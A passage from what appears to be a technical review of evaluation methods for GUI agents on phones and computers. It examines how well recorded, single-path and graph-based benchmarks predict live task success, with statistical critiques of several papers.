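All three agents scored 4 to 10 points higher in live tests than on recorded data. But the paper reports live results for a version of UItron with additional reinforcement learning and recorded results for the version without it, so some of UItron's gain may come from that training. Only UI-TARS-1.5-7B was the same model in both tests.

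Even that comparison is unreliable, because the two tests use different sets of tasks. If UI-TARS had failed all 23 of the dropped tasks in the recorded test, its recorded success rate on the other 86 would have been about 37%, almost the same as its live score. The sets may also differ in some other way, because the recorded percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 116 but not out of 109. With 86 tasks, sampling error alone is about plus or minus 10 percentage points.

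### Separating false negatives from recovery

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap between their recorded and live scores mainly to tasks that have several workable plans. Zeng and colleagues explain theirs by the fact that a live agent can go back after a mistake, while a recorded test fails the task immediately. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither paper counts how many of the successful live runs contained a real mistake.

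The hand reviews allow a rough estimate of how often UI-TARS, which matched 77.4% of the recorded steps, acted correctly. If 26% of its mismatches were valid, as in the *GUICourse* sample, it was correct on 83% of steps. At that rate, it would complete 40% of five-step tasks if it never recovered from an error, compared with the 38.9% that Zeng and colleagues measured live. False negatives could therefore account for the whole gap between the recorded and live results. Using the *CogAgent* figure of 42% instead raises the estimate to 50%, in which case some aspect of the live test would have to be lowering the agent's success rate.

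The same calculation gives a different answer for the web study. With a human identifying the elements, GPT-4V matched about 63% of steps, and the tasks averaged roughly seven steps. To reach 51.1% live success without recovery, about 75% of its mismatches would have to be valid. The formula fits these tasks badly, since it predicts that GPT-4V would match every step in 4% of them, but GPT-4V did so in 13.3%. Shortening the tasks in the formula until it reproduces the 13.3% lowers the required share to about 60%, still well above either hand review. Recovery probably explains a substantial part of this gap. GPT-4V, which the researchers had not trained on Mind2Web demonstrations, may also have had more ways of doing things differently from the annotators.

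A better answer would need two sets of human labels for the same agent and tasks. People would label each action that differs from the recorded one as valid or wrong, and evaluators would recalculate the recorded score with the valid ones accepted. The labelers would also mark the mistakes in each successful live run, to show how many of those runs depended on a correction. Changing the recorded test can also reveal some recovery. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026), a paper on agents that check the effects of their own actions, shows the agent the same screen again after a mismatch so that it can try something else. But an agent that proposed a valid alternative also gets the unchanged screen back, as if its action had failed.

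## Recorded datasets that accept several routes

A recorded test gives fewer false negatives if it stores more than one correct answer. Some datasets list several valid actions for each screen on a single reference path. Others combine many demonstrations into a graph that the agent can navigate much as it would an app. A method that takes less work keeps one correct answer per step but lets the agent try again after a mismatch.

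### Several valid actions on one path

Im and colleagues built MobiBench by adding alternative actions to existing demonstrations. They took tasks and reference paths from three earlier datasets and made a recorded version of AndroidWorld. For every screen, two language models proposed all the actions that could advance the task. Annotators then removed wrong proposals and added missing ones. Three annotators checked each step independently, and the majority decided. None of the 27 annotators was an expert. In pilot studies, annotators had struggled to pick one best action among several plausible ones, but they were good at spotting wrong actions in a list.

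The finished dataset has 508 tasks in 66 apps. Its 4,173 screens average 2.95 valid actions each, and crowded screens tend to have more. AgentNetBench, a recorded test for desktop agents, also allows several actions per step.

A step counts as correct if the agent's action matches any action on the list. The agent then gets the demonstrator's next screen and history, as in a single-path test, even if it chose another action. In the car rental task with three filters, the list holds three actions on the first screen, two on the second and one on the last. An agent that sets the filters in a random order always passes, but it would fail a single-path test five times out of six. For a form with five fields, annotators need to list 15 actions on five screens instead of recording 120 demonstrations.

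Im and colleagues estimate that recording every valid route would require 6,533 pages, 6.6 times the 991 their approach requires. These figures apparently cover only the 105 AndroidWorld tasks, which average 9.43 steps.

Because annotators recorded only the pages on the reference path, they had to judge most alternatives without seeing where they led, and a menu that looks promising may not contain the setting. The agent can also get credit for work it never does. Im and colleagues told the models to list tapping a search field as well as typing into it, which would fix the "venison goulash" error in AndroidControl. But if the demonstrator typed straight away and the agent taps the field first, the next stored screen already contains the text.

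### How often a single path rejects a valid action

Im and colleagues write that single-path datasets have up to a 66% chance of penalising a valid action. The figure is 1 − 1/2.95, where 2.95 is the average number of valid actions per screen, and it assumes that the agent is equally likely to choose any of them. Even under that assumption, 66% is a maximum, because the number of valid actions varies between screens. If half the screens had one valid action and the other half had 4.9, the average would still be 2.95, but a single-path dataset would penalise only about 40% of the agent's valid actions.

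Real agents don't choose evenly. The AndroidWorld screens have 2.38 valid actions on average. If an agent had only a 1/2.38 chance of matching the demonstrator on each screen, it would match a whole nine-step path about once in 2,500 tasks. Yet when Im and colleagues tested an agent on these tasks, its single-path score was 48% of its score with several valid actions. Let q again be the probability that a valid action is also the demonstrated one. Over T steps,

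q^T = 16.18 / 33.97 = 0.48

If T is the average, 9.43, then q is 0.92. The tasks the agent completed were probably shorter than average, and if T is 5, q is 0.86. The chance of rejecting a valid action is therefore roughly 8–14% per step, close to the estimate from the hand reviews of *CogAgent* and *GUICourse*. Agents and demonstrators probably both favour the most obvious action. The effect on whole tasks is still large. On the full dataset, the best GPT-4.1 agent scored 42.7% when several actions counted as valid and 27.4% when only one did.

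Accepting more alternative actions in the middle of a task doesn't help an agent that fails to open the app or to declare the task finished. Four models with about seven billion parameters completed between 0% and 7.7% of MobiBench tasks, but 29–39% when Im and colleagues left out those steps.

### The comparison with live runs

Im and colleagues compared AndroidWorld's checker with three human judges as part of a test of MobiBench itself. They also scored the same GPT-4.1 agent on the single reference path and on the path with several valid actions, and averaged the results over three runs. The table groups the tasks by the average number of elements on their screens.

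| Elements per screen | Tasks | Single path | Several actions | Live checker | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 43 | 20.9% | 41.9% | 44.6% | 46.5% |
| 26–40 | 46 | 6.5% | 21.7% | 23.2% | 24.4% |
| More than 40 | 16 | 29.2% | 47.9% | 14.6% | 17.4% |
| All tasks | 105 | 16.2% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 32.3% |
| Reported agreement with people | | 50.15% | 94.72% | 94.90% | |

Across all tasks, adding other valid actions to a dataset's accepted answers removes almost all of the gap between the single-path score and human judgment. This doesn't require the checking code or longer running time of a live test.

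Like the live checker's 94.90%, the other two agreement rates seem to compare total pass rates. One formula reproduces all three to within 0.02 points:

agreement = 1 − |score − human score| / human score

The group results in the table limit how often the recorded test and the human judges could have agreed on individual tasks. On the most crowded screens, the test with several valid actions passed the equivalent of 4.9 more tasks than the judges did, and in the other two groups it passed 2.0 and 1.2 fewer. At least 8.1 of the 105 verdicts must therefore differ, so agreement can be at most about 92%. The true figure could be much lower. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with these success rates would agree on about 56% of tasks. Even a perfect recorded test would not agree completely with the judges, because they judged separate live runs and the agent doesn't always act the same way.

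The difference between 94.72% and 94.90% is also far too small to matter. A one-point change in the success rate moves the agreement figure by about three points, and with 105 tasks the sampling error on the success rate is around nine points.

The score that accepts several valid actions also errs in both directions when tasks are grouped by length. On tasks of 5–11 steps, it was 41.7%, compared with 31.5% from human judges. On longer tasks, it was 19.5%, compared with 24.5% from human judges and zero from the single-path score. Im and colleagues point out that one wrong action fails the whole task in MobiBench, whereas a live agent can go back. MobiBench's overall score is accurate partly because these failures offset passes that the agent would not have earned on a phone.

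### Why a recorded score can be too high

A recorded score is not a reliable lower bound on an agent's performance, even though recorded tests may seem too strict. On the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, the score was 47.9% under scoring that accepted several valid actions and 17.4% according to human judges.

Im and colleagues attribute this to the choice of reference path. People who record demonstrations tend to take the most direct route. If the agent starts on a longer route, the evaluator accepts its action and then returns the agent to the short path.

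Suppose the demonstrator found a recipe by searching for its name, and the agent starts scrolling through a list of several hundred recipes. Scrolling can lead to the recipe, so it counts as a valid action. But the next stored screen shows the demonstrator's search results, and the agent only has to tap the right one. On a live phone, it would have to keep scrolling until it spotted the recipe. An agent that gets 95% of its actions right completes 74% of six-step tasks but only 46% of 15-step tasks, so replacing a long route with a short one can raise its score considerably.

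The history may also help the agent. GPT-4.1's score on the full dataset rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it received a one-line summary of each earlier step instead of its raw output. In MobiBench, the history always follows the demonstrator's successful actions. On a phone, the summaries would also have to cover the agent's own detours and mistakes, so the gain could be smaller.

A strict single-path test should, in principle, give a lower bound on how often an agent completes tasks. An agent that passes has chosen every demonstrated action, so if the phone responds as it did for the demonstrator, the agent will reach the same screens and complete the task. Accepting several routes removes this guarantee, because an agent can pass without following any one route from start to finish.

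However, even the single-path score on the crowded screens was twice the live score, at 29.2% and 14.6%. Putting the agent back on the short path can't explain this, since a run that passes a single-path test never leaves the path. The difference could be chance, since with 16 tasks and three runs each, it amounts to 14 successes out of 48 versus 7. The live phone may also have responded differently from the recording, such as by loading a page late. Loose matching can also raise a recorded score above the live one by accepting wrong actions, such as the tap on the Wi-Fi switch that passed under the 14% rule in the Bluetooth example. FLAN-T5-XL's recorded score was also well above its live one, but only when the evaluators allowed one mismatch. A recorded score is thus a lower bound on the live score only if the matching is strict, the reference path is the only accepted route and the live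 device behaves like the recording.

### Merging demonstrations into a graph

Im and colleagues suggest keeping extra reference paths for tasks where annotators' routes differ greatly in length. A graph is a more general way to store several routes. Its nodes are screens, and each edge is an action that leads from one screen to another. If the agent's action matches an edge, the evaluator shows it the next screen. The agent can therefore see the result of its choice, follow a longer route to the end and sometimes go back after a mistake, without a phone.

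Merging routes into a graph matters because they often pass through the same screens. Five form fields can be filled in 120 orders, but there are 32 combinations of filled and empty fields, so a graph needs 32 screens and 80 actions. *MobiFlow* (2026), which describes a graph dataset of 240 tasks in 20 apps, reports that an app screen has an average of 55.8 interactive elements, of which 1.7 are relevant to a given task. Posting a comment on the social network Weibo takes about 15 steps, and seven demonstrations covered all the valid routes. Recording them, building the graph and checking it took less than ten minutes.

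Other datasets start from automatic exploration. *Mobile-Bench-v2* (2025) was an early multi-path test of this kind. *SMAN-Bench* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) appears to be a later version of it, with 12,856 tasks in 49 apps. It uses Mobile3M, a collection of about three million screens that a program gathered by tapping, scrolling and typing its way through apps. Models then wrote tasks to fit paths through this collection. This takes little human work, but the paths come from a program's exploration rather than from people trying to do something.

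*ColorBench* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combined both approaches to build a graph for 175 long tasks, most of which involve more than one app. Models explored the upper levels of four Chinese apps, while people carried out the long tasks on phones and took a screenshot at each step. A model filled in the actions between screenshots, and people checked them. The researchers also ran agents on the tasks and added some of their wrong turns to the graph. Removing near-duplicates left 1,989 screenshots.

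For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 249 requests from older adults, such as making the on-screen text bigger. They used graphs for 119 of these tasks, in five apps where live runs would have involved payments, private data or unstable content. Annotators recorded several routes for each task on physical phones.

### When two screens count as the same

To merge demonstrations, developers need a rule for deciding which screens count as the same. The rule can't require every pixel to match, because the clock, advertisements and recommendations change between visits. But a rule that ignores too many differences can let an agent pass a task wrongly. For example, two hotel lists may look alike when only one has the price limit set. If the developers merge them, an agent that never set the limit can continue along a route recorded with the limit in place and pass. Keeping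 equivalent screens separate can also cause errors, because an agent may reach a screen where the next valid action wasn't recorded and fail.

| Dataset | Rule for merging screens | Action with no edge in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| SMAN-Bench | Available actions and pixels are similar enough, or the buttons have the same values | Searches outside a prepared list are invalid |
| ColorBench | Descriptions are similar, and no action separates the two screens | Not specified, apart from recorded wrong turns |
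| ElderBench | Layout features, key texts, app and components match | Counts as a mismatch |
| MobiFlow | Screens have the same label, based on which actions lead where | Screen stays the same, goes blank or shows a prompt |

The rule in ColorBench deals most directly with the hotel problem. A language model describes each screenshot, and software finds pairs with similar descriptions. The same model then checks each pair to determine whether a user would have to act to turn one screen into the other. Adding an item to a shopping cart creates a new node, even though it may change only a small number on the screen. Screens that differ only in their recommended products share a node. The evaluator keeps several screenshots for such a node and shows one at random, which imitates some of the variation in a real app. People checked the merged graph, but any rule based on screenshots can miss a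 difference that isn't visible on the screen.

The second rule in SMAN-Bench is broader. It can merge the results of the same search in two browsers, so the agent may use either browser.

### Leaving the graph

No graph contains every action an agent might try. SMAN-Bench can't store results for every possible search, so a sensible query fails if it isn't on the prepared list. Zhan and colleagues accept taps within 50 pixels of the recorded point and approximate matches for text, but every action must still correspond to an edge in the graph. An agent that takes a valid but unrecorded route is wrongly marked as failing, as it would be in a dataset with a single recorded path.

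Wrong actions are a harder problem, since an agent can make far more mistakes than anyone can record. Song and colleagues include typical ones, so an agent can notice that it is on the wrong page and go back. The success rate of an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL-32B rose from 17.1% to 25.1% when they added a component that reviews earlier actions. But the recorded mistakes came partly from models they had run on the tasks, so a new agent that behaves differently may sooner take an action the graph doesn't cover. *MobiFlow* excludes wrong routes, arguing that agents in commercial use should complete more than 95% of tasks and shouldn't stray from correct routes.

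Xu and colleagues compared graph scores with single-path scores in 30 cases, using three agent designs with various models on simple and complex tasks. The graph score was higher in 21 cases, lower in seven and equal in two. On simple tasks, one agent based on Qwen-VL-Max scored 20.5% in the single-path test but 12.6% in the graph test. They point out that a single-path test supplies a correct history at every step, while an agent in a graph continues from its own earlier choices and can get stuck. This can lower step accuracy, but it shouldn't make an agent fail tasks on which it had matched every step, because the graph contains that path too. Chance or some other difference between the tests must explain those cases.

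There is little evidence on how well graph scores agree with live results. Song and colleagues ran some ColorBench tasks on a physical phone, but they list only examples that failed in both settings and give no agreement rate, so their results don't show how often an agent passes one test and fails the other. The reasons for failure often differed. In one task, the agent had to forward all of a restaurant's set meals to a contact. On the phone it kept tapping a button to claim a deal, while in the graph it shared only one meal. Song and colleagues also found that agents tried an average of only 1.9 different actions per screen, which they take as evidence that a finite graph is enough. But they counted those actions during runs on ColorBench itself, so the figure doesn't show how many other screens the agents would have reached on a phone.

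ElderBench includes both live and graph tests. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 76.2% of the live tasks and 16.0% of the graph tasks, while UI-Venus-1.5 completed 50.8% and 31.1%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that live agents benefited from being able to recover and take other routes. But the two tests use different tasks in different apps, so the scores don't show how well the tests agree, and the difference in tasks may explain why the models' ranking reversed. *MobiFlow* claims closer agreement with human judgement than AndroidWorld achieves, but its tasks and apps also differ from AndroidWorld's, so any advantage is hard to attribute to the graph.

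### Returning the unchanged screen

*Don't Act Blindly* adds retries to AndroidControl without recording new data. After a mismatch, the agent sees the same screen again. For a task with T demonstrated steps, it has 2T attempts in total, so it can complete a five-step task with up to five mismatches.

The method assumes that a failed action changes nothing. This is realistic when a tap misses a button or the phone doesn't respond. In support, the paper cites an earlier study of 1,265 runs, in which timeouts from repeated, ineffective actions made up 72.3% of failures. That finding shows that agents often get stuck, but not that most wrong actions leave the screen unchanged. For example, tapping the wrong hotel opens that hotel's page, and the agent then has to go back. The paper acknowledges that its method doesn't cover unintended navigation, partly completed changes or crashes.

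The table compares success with and without retries for four models, including VeriGUI-7B, which the researchers trained to check whether its previous action had worked. The last column comes from a separate test that adds a wrong action to the agent's history, leaves the screen unchanged, and requires the agent to propose the demonstrated action.

| Agent | Steps matched | Tasks, no retries | Tasks, with retries | Recovery from planted errors |
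|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.8% | 6.2% | 10.6% | 34.1% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 45.5% |
| UI-S1-7B | 44.5% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 43.6% |
| VeriGUI-7B | 51.1% | 16.7% | 23.5% | 52.5% |

Retries add only three to seven points. If a second attempt were as likely to match as a first, an agent with VeriGUI-7B's step accuracy would complete about 65% of five-step tasks within ten attempts. The agents must therefore keep failing at the same steps. They score much higher on recovery from planted errors, though for three of the four models that score is within about two points of ordinary step accuracy. This test is easier than correcting their own mistakes, because an agent that would not have made the planted mistake can carry out the step as usual.

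*Don't Act Blindly* treats the gain from retries as the share of tasks that agents complete through error recovery. Some of that gain may instead come from agents that first proposed a valid alternative and then switched to the demonstrator's choice. An agent that ticks free cancellation before setting the price limit sees that the box is still empty and may conclude that its tap missed. If it keeps tapping the box, it runs out of attempts and fails, even though its first tap would have worked on a phone.

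Combining retries with a larger set of valid actions would reduce this problem. *MobiFlow* does this by accepting any valid route in its recorded graph and leaving the screen unchanged after any other action. The agent can therefore retry after a mistake, but it still never has to find its way back from the wrong page.

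## Whether recorded scores predict live success

A recorded test can rank agents correctly even when all their scores are wrong. For example, if it marked exactly half of each agent's correct runs as failures, every score would be too low, but the ranking would still be correct. Developers often need only the ranking, for instance to choose between two models or to check whether a change in training helped.

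A test can rank agents in the wrong order when its errors affect some agents more than others. In Zheng and colleagues' web study, for example, FLAN-T5-XL beat GPT-4V on the recorded tasks when one mismatch was allowed, but did far worse than GPT-4V on the live websites.

### A guarantee based on step accuracy

Yang and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often an agent completes live tasks, given its step accuracy. The proof uses five quantities.

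| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J | Probability that the agent completes a live task |
| H | Maximum number of steps in a run |
| M | Step accuracy on the recorded screens |
| η | Probability, on those screens, of a valid action other than the demonstrated one |
| C | The most by which any screen is more common in live runs than in the recording |

The proof assumes that every failed run contains at least one invalid action, meaning one that does not correctly advance the task. The probability of failure, 1 − J, is then no greater than the probability of making at least one invalid action in H steps. If eₜ is the probability of an invalid action at step t, that is in turn no greater than the sum over all the steps:

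1 − J ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + e_H

A recorded test can't measure eₜ, because it never sees a live run. On the recorded screens, though, the agent matches the demonstrator with probability M and chooses another valid action with probability η, which leaves 1 − M − η for invalid actions. Live runs may contain more of the screens on which the agent does badly. But if no screen is more than C times as common at any step of a live run as it is in the recording, invalid actions can't be more than C times as common either:

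eₜ ≤ C(1 − M − η)

Adding up the H steps and rearranging gives the guarantee:

J ≥ 1 − H·C·(1 − M − η)

For ten-step tasks with C = 1, suppose an agent's step accuracy on the recorded test is 60%. If η is 0.38, the agent makes an invalid move on 2% of steps, and the guarantee is 1 − 10 × 0.02 = 80%. If η is 0.30, the recorded score is still 60%, but the agent makes an invalid move on 10% of steps, and the guarantee is 1 − 10 × 0.10 = 0.

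Both values of η are very optimistic, because they mean that 95% and 75% of the agent's mismatches are valid, whereas the hand reviews in *GUICourse* and *CogAgent* found 26% and 42%. With the shares from those reviews, an agent needs a step accuracy of 83–86% before the formula guarantees any success on ten-step tasks, and about 97% before it guarantees a success rate of 80%.

An agent may complete some live tasks even when its guaranteed minimum success rate is zero. If it has a 10% chance of an invalid action at each step and its errors are independent, it has a 35% chance of completing ten steps without one. It may also recover from some of its mistakes, which the proof allows but the minimum does not include.

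### Conditions for the guarantee

The most demanding condition is that the agent never reaches a kind of screen that is missing from the recording. If it does, C is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. Demonstrators mostly avoid mistakes, so recordings contain few of the screens that follow one. Step accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well an agent that opens the wrong hotel can find its way back.

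The condition is even harder to meet if read strictly, because the device's state in the proof includes the task and the history. An agent that ticks free cancellation before setting the price limit therefore enters a state that the demonstrator never reached, even though its action was valid. With one demonstration per task, the guarantee can cover such an agent only if similar screens and histories count as the same state.

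Whether C equals 1 also depends on which mixes of screens are compared. Yang and colleagues compare the mix at each step with the mix in the whole recording. If every run starts on the home screen, and the home screen makes up a tenth of a dataset of ten-step tasks, then it is ten times as common at step 1 as in the recording. C is therefore at least 10, even for an agent that copies the demonstrator perfectly, and the 80% guarantee in the example no longer follows. Comparing the average mix over the whole run with the recording instead gives C = 1 for an agent that stays on the demonstrated path. The proof still works with this change, because the sum of the error probabilities depends only on that average.

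The proof also requires every demonstrated action to be valid, although Yang and colleagues themselves found errors in about 20% of AndroidControl's labels. Some runs also fail without an invalid action. For example, an agent scrolling through several hundred recipes makes progress at every step but can run out of steps before it finds the right one.

### How a worse agent can score higher

Even where the guarantee holds, it doesn't rank agents. A higher minimum for one agent doesn't mean it completes more tasks, and η can differ between agents. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference in η with a single decision. The table applies their numbers to the two filters in the hotel task, where the demonstrator set the price limit first and the agent succeeds if it starts with either filter.

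| | Price limit first | Free cancellation first | Wrong action | Recorded score | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Agent B | 40% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 50% |

Agent B scores twice as high because it more often does what the demonstrator did, but it makes five times as many mistakes.

The agent with the higher step accuracy acts correctly more often only if its lead in M is larger than the other agent's lead in η. The hand reviews suggest that η can vary considerably. An agent that matches 70% of steps, with 26% of its mismatches valid, acts correctly on about 78% of steps, and so does an agent that matches 62%, with 42% of its mismatches valid. An eight-point lead in step accuracy could therefore reflect only a closer match to the annotators' choices.

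### Correlations between recorded and live scores

Researchers usually test whether this happens often enough to matter by correlating the two scores across agents. R² is the share of the variation in live scores that a straight-line fit to the recorded scores accounts for. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the agents and is 1 if both tests rank them identically.

Qu and colleagues used their toolkit, GUIEvalKit, to make the comparison for six models. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on open models for operating computers, compares AgentNetBench with OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. The scores Yang and colleagues published for 17 agents allow a third comparison. Figures with a dagger are calculated from the papers' published scores.

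| Recorded test | Live test | Sample | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five phone datasets (Qu and colleagues) | AndroidWorld | 6 models | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the agent's own outputs in the history | AndroidWorld | 6 models | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| AndroidControl-v2 (Yang and colleagues) | AndroidWorld | 17 agents | 0.70† | 0.79† |
| AgentNetBench (Wang and colleagues) | OSWorld-Verified, 15 steps | 5 models | 0.92† | 0.90† |

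Six models are too few for a firm conclusion. If recorded scores were unrelated to live success, a rank correlation of 0.66 or higher would still occur about 9% of the time. A straight line fitted to Qu and colleagues' six points typically misses the live score by around 17 percentage points, so a recorded score is a poor predictor of the level of live success.

The recorded scores rank the models better than 0.66 suggests. The top three models completed 65.9%, 66.4% and 67.0% of AndroidWorld, differences of about one task, so ranking them in the wrong order matters little. Of the 15 possible pairs of models, 11 differ by more than five points in live success, and the recorded scores order ten of those 11 correctly.

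The 17 agents provide stronger evidence because Yang and colleagues tested them all themselves under a common protocol. Thirteen are single models, and four combine a GPT model with UGround, a separate model that locates elements on the screen. A straight line fitted to the recorded and live scores typically misses an agent's live score by about seven points. When two agents were more than ten points apart on the recorded test, the one with the higher recorded score also scored higher on AndroidWorld, except in one pair that tied.

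Smaller differences in recorded scores were much less predictive of live success. Six of the agents scored between 56.5% and 59.3% on the recorded test, a range well within its sampling error, but completed between 25.2% and 42.6% of the live tasks. Within this group, agents with higher recorded scores did not tend to complete more live tasks. The overall correlation is high because the agents ranged widely in ability, and some could barely operate a phone, so it doesn't help a developer choose between two good models with similar scores.

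AgentNetBench has the highest figures in the table and the smallest sample. It consists of 100 tasks on Windows and macOS, whereas OSWorld runs on Ubuntu. Wang and colleagues argue that recorded and live scores should agree best when live agents have few steps, because they then have little chance to correct mistakes and their first choices matter most. With a limit of 15 steps, they find that the two scores follow a power law:

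J = A × Mᵏ

Here A and k are constants fitted to the data. For the five models that appear in both sets of published results, k is about 13, so a rise in step accuracy from 75% to 76% would correspond to a rise in live success from, say, 25% to almost 30%. A straight line fits these five models about as well, though a steep curve is plausible because small differences at each step multiply over a task. Most of the correlation comes from the gap between two general-purpose models, at 3.0% and 4.4% live success, and three models built for computer use, at 24–30%.

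### Histories with the agent's own outputs

Changing the history an agent receives can bring a recorded test closer to live use. Qu and colleagues do this in what they call semi-online evaluation, where the history includes the agent's own reasoning and action at each step where its action matched the demonstrated one. The other steps and all the screens still come from the recording. Evaluation is somewhat slower because the steps of a task must run in order, but evaluators can still run many tasks at once.

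Most models score somewhat higher this way. The average share of steps matched rose from 59.4% to 63.1% for Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, though it hardly changed for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In a separate experiment with GUI-Owl-7B, Qu and colleagues replaced varying shares of the recorded history with outputs from the model's own successful attempts. The model matched more steps as they replaced more of the history, and replacing recent steps helped most. A live history would also include the agent's mistakes, so the higher scores are not necessarily more realistic.

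The evidence that semi-online scores predict live success better than ordinary scores is weak. The rank correlation rises from 0.66 to 0.77 only because two models swap places. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 56.7% in the ordinary test and 55.9% in the semi-online test, while Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking scores 54.5% and 57.7%. On AndroidWorld, Qwen2.5-VL-3B completed 13.0% of the tasks and Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking 52.0%, so the swap improves the ranking if the scores are right.

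But Qu and colleagues give two different semi-online scores for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, 57.7% in the correlation data and 54.8% in the main results. With the lower score, the two models stay in the wrong order and the rank correlation remains 0.66, while R² rises only from 0.48 to 0.54. Even with the higher score, the semi-online test's advantage depends on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Without that model, R² is 0.67 for the ordinary test and 0.65 for the semi-online one. Qu and colleagues present the method as an approximation that doesn't replace live tests.

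They also mention Semi-Online Performance, a related measure from the paper on UI-S1, a GUI agent that learns from histories that it partly generates itself. This measure is also meant to match interactive use more closely. Neither method shows the agent how its mistakes would have changed the screen.

### Comparing versions during training

Developers also use recorded scores to track a model during training and choose which version to keep. This should be easier than comparing unrelated models, because the versions share much of their behaviour. However, reinforcement learning on recorded steps rewards the model for matching the demonstrator, so M can rise because the model stops taking other valid actions.

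Yang and colleagues tried to limit this with a penalty that keeps the model's choices close to those it made before reinforcement learning began. They trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters with and without the penalty, and tested intermediate versions on AndroidControl and AndroidWorld. Training reward rose almost identically in both cases, but without the penalty the models' choices became much less varied, and their scores on both tests later fell.

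Across the intermediate versions, recorded and live scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. The rank correlations were 0.83 and 0.53, respectively. The Pearson correlation is the square root of R² when the fitted line rises. The reported significance levels imply about 14 versions in each group.

The difference between the groups is only suggestive. Even if the 14 points in each group were independent, a gap between correlations of 0.89 and 0.63 would arise by chance about one time in ten, and successive versions of one model are not independent. Each group also mixes the two model sizes. If the larger model is better on both recorded and live tests, that alone creates a correlation, even if recorded scores can't identify the best version of either model.

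Yang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the effect as well. They prove that limiting how far the model moves from its starting point also limits C and η. For C, the limit contains the term

H√(2ε) / ρ

where ε is the largest change the penalty allows in any state and ρ is the frequency of the rarest state in the recording. With ten steps, ε = 0.01 and a rarest state that makes up one recorded step in a thousand, the term is about 1,400, which leaves C practically unrestricted. The limit on η is also loose unless the starting model already matches the demonstrator on nearly every step. The case for the penalty therefore rests on the experiment.

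A control experiment supports the idea that scores are easier to predict when a task has one step and one right answer. Yang and colleagues trained models to locate a described element on a screenshot and tested them on two datasets. Without any penalty, the correlation between the two scores was about 0.98. Both datasets were recorded, so the result shows that one recorded score can predict another, but not that either predicts live success.

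Recorded scores can also miss an improvement in live performance. Before reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues compared several ways of training the 3-billion-parameter model on demonstrations. Adding examples without written reasoning and giving more weight to the action raised its AndroidWorld score from 5.2% to 13.0%, or from 6 tasks to 15. Its score on recorded phone tasks fell slightly, from 45.7% to 44.5%.

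### Agents that change places

The table shows four pairs in which the agent with the higher recorded score did worse live. The first three live results are from AndroidWorld, and the last is from OSWorld-Verified with a limit of 15 steps.

| Higher recorded score | Lower recorded score | Recorded | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 56.7% vs 54.5% | 13.0% vs 52.0% |
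| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 46.5% vs 37.2% | 7.8% vs 18.3% |
| GUI-Libra-3B | GPT-4o with UGround | 57.3% vs 57.0% | 25.2% vs 42.6% |
| OpenCUA-7B | OpenAI's computer-use agent | 75.2% vs 73.1% | 24.3% vs 26.0% |

The first reversal is by far the largest, but it may involve faulty data. In Qu and colleagues' main results, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and UI-TARS-2B have scores identical to two decimal places on four of the five datasets, which suggests a copying error. The 56.7% average doesn't follow from those scores, so it may come from a separate calculation.

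In the first two pairs, the better live agent is a "thinking" model, which writes out its reasoning before it acts. Qu and colleagues found that reasoning makes a model's choices more varied. It helped on steps where the model was unreliable but introduced errors on steps the model usually got right, and the average fell. When a step counted as correct if any of eight attempts matched, models did better with reasoning than without. A live agent can often try again after a failed action, so it may gain more from eventually finding the right action than it loses from being less consistent.

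Yang and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. A version of GUI-Libra-3B trained and tested without reasoning scored 43.4% on recorded web tasks, slightly above the standard version's 42.7%. On AndroidWorld, it completed only 12.2% of tasks, compared with 25.2% for the standard version. Leaving out reasoning also lowered the score on recorded phone tasks, from 55.8% to 48.7%, so some recorded tests do show part of the benefit of reasoning.

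Reasoning doesn't explain the third pair, since GUI-Libra-3B also writes out its reasoning. The recorded scores are nearly equal, but the live scores differ by 20 of 115 tasks, which is too many to attribute to chance. One possible cause is training on similar recordings. GUI-Libra's training data included demonstrations from AndroidControl, so the model could learn the annotators' habits as well as how to operate a phone.

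The details of the recorded scores fit this account. GUI-Libra-3B hit the demonstrated target more often than GPT-4o with UGround (68.2% to 58.7%), but the GPT-4o agent chose the demonstrated type of action more often (73.9% to 70.4%). When the agents also received a description of each step, the gap in hitting targets narrowed from 9.5 to 5.8 points. Some of GPT-4o's misses may therefore have been different choices of target rather than badly aimed taps, although both agents scored above 80% with the descriptions, which also left less room for a gap.

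A small difference in how often the agents choose valid actions could produce the whole gap in live success. If a task takes nine steps and agents never recover from mistakes, a success rate of 42.6% corresponds to acting correctly on 91% of steps, and 25.2% to acting correctly on 86%. GPT-4o would only need to choose a valid alternative to the recorded action five percentage points more often than GUI-Libra-3B, and the recorded test would count those choices as errors.

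Similar training data can't be the full explanation, however. GUI-Libra-4B and GUI-Libra-8B learned from the same recordings, yet both scored 42.6% live, close to the trend across the 17 agents. GUI-Libra-3B and GUI-Libra-7B, which fall well below the trend, are built on the older Qwen2.5-VL. Training also raised GUI-Libra-3B's live score from 3.5% to 25.2%, so the model must have learned more than the annotators' habits.

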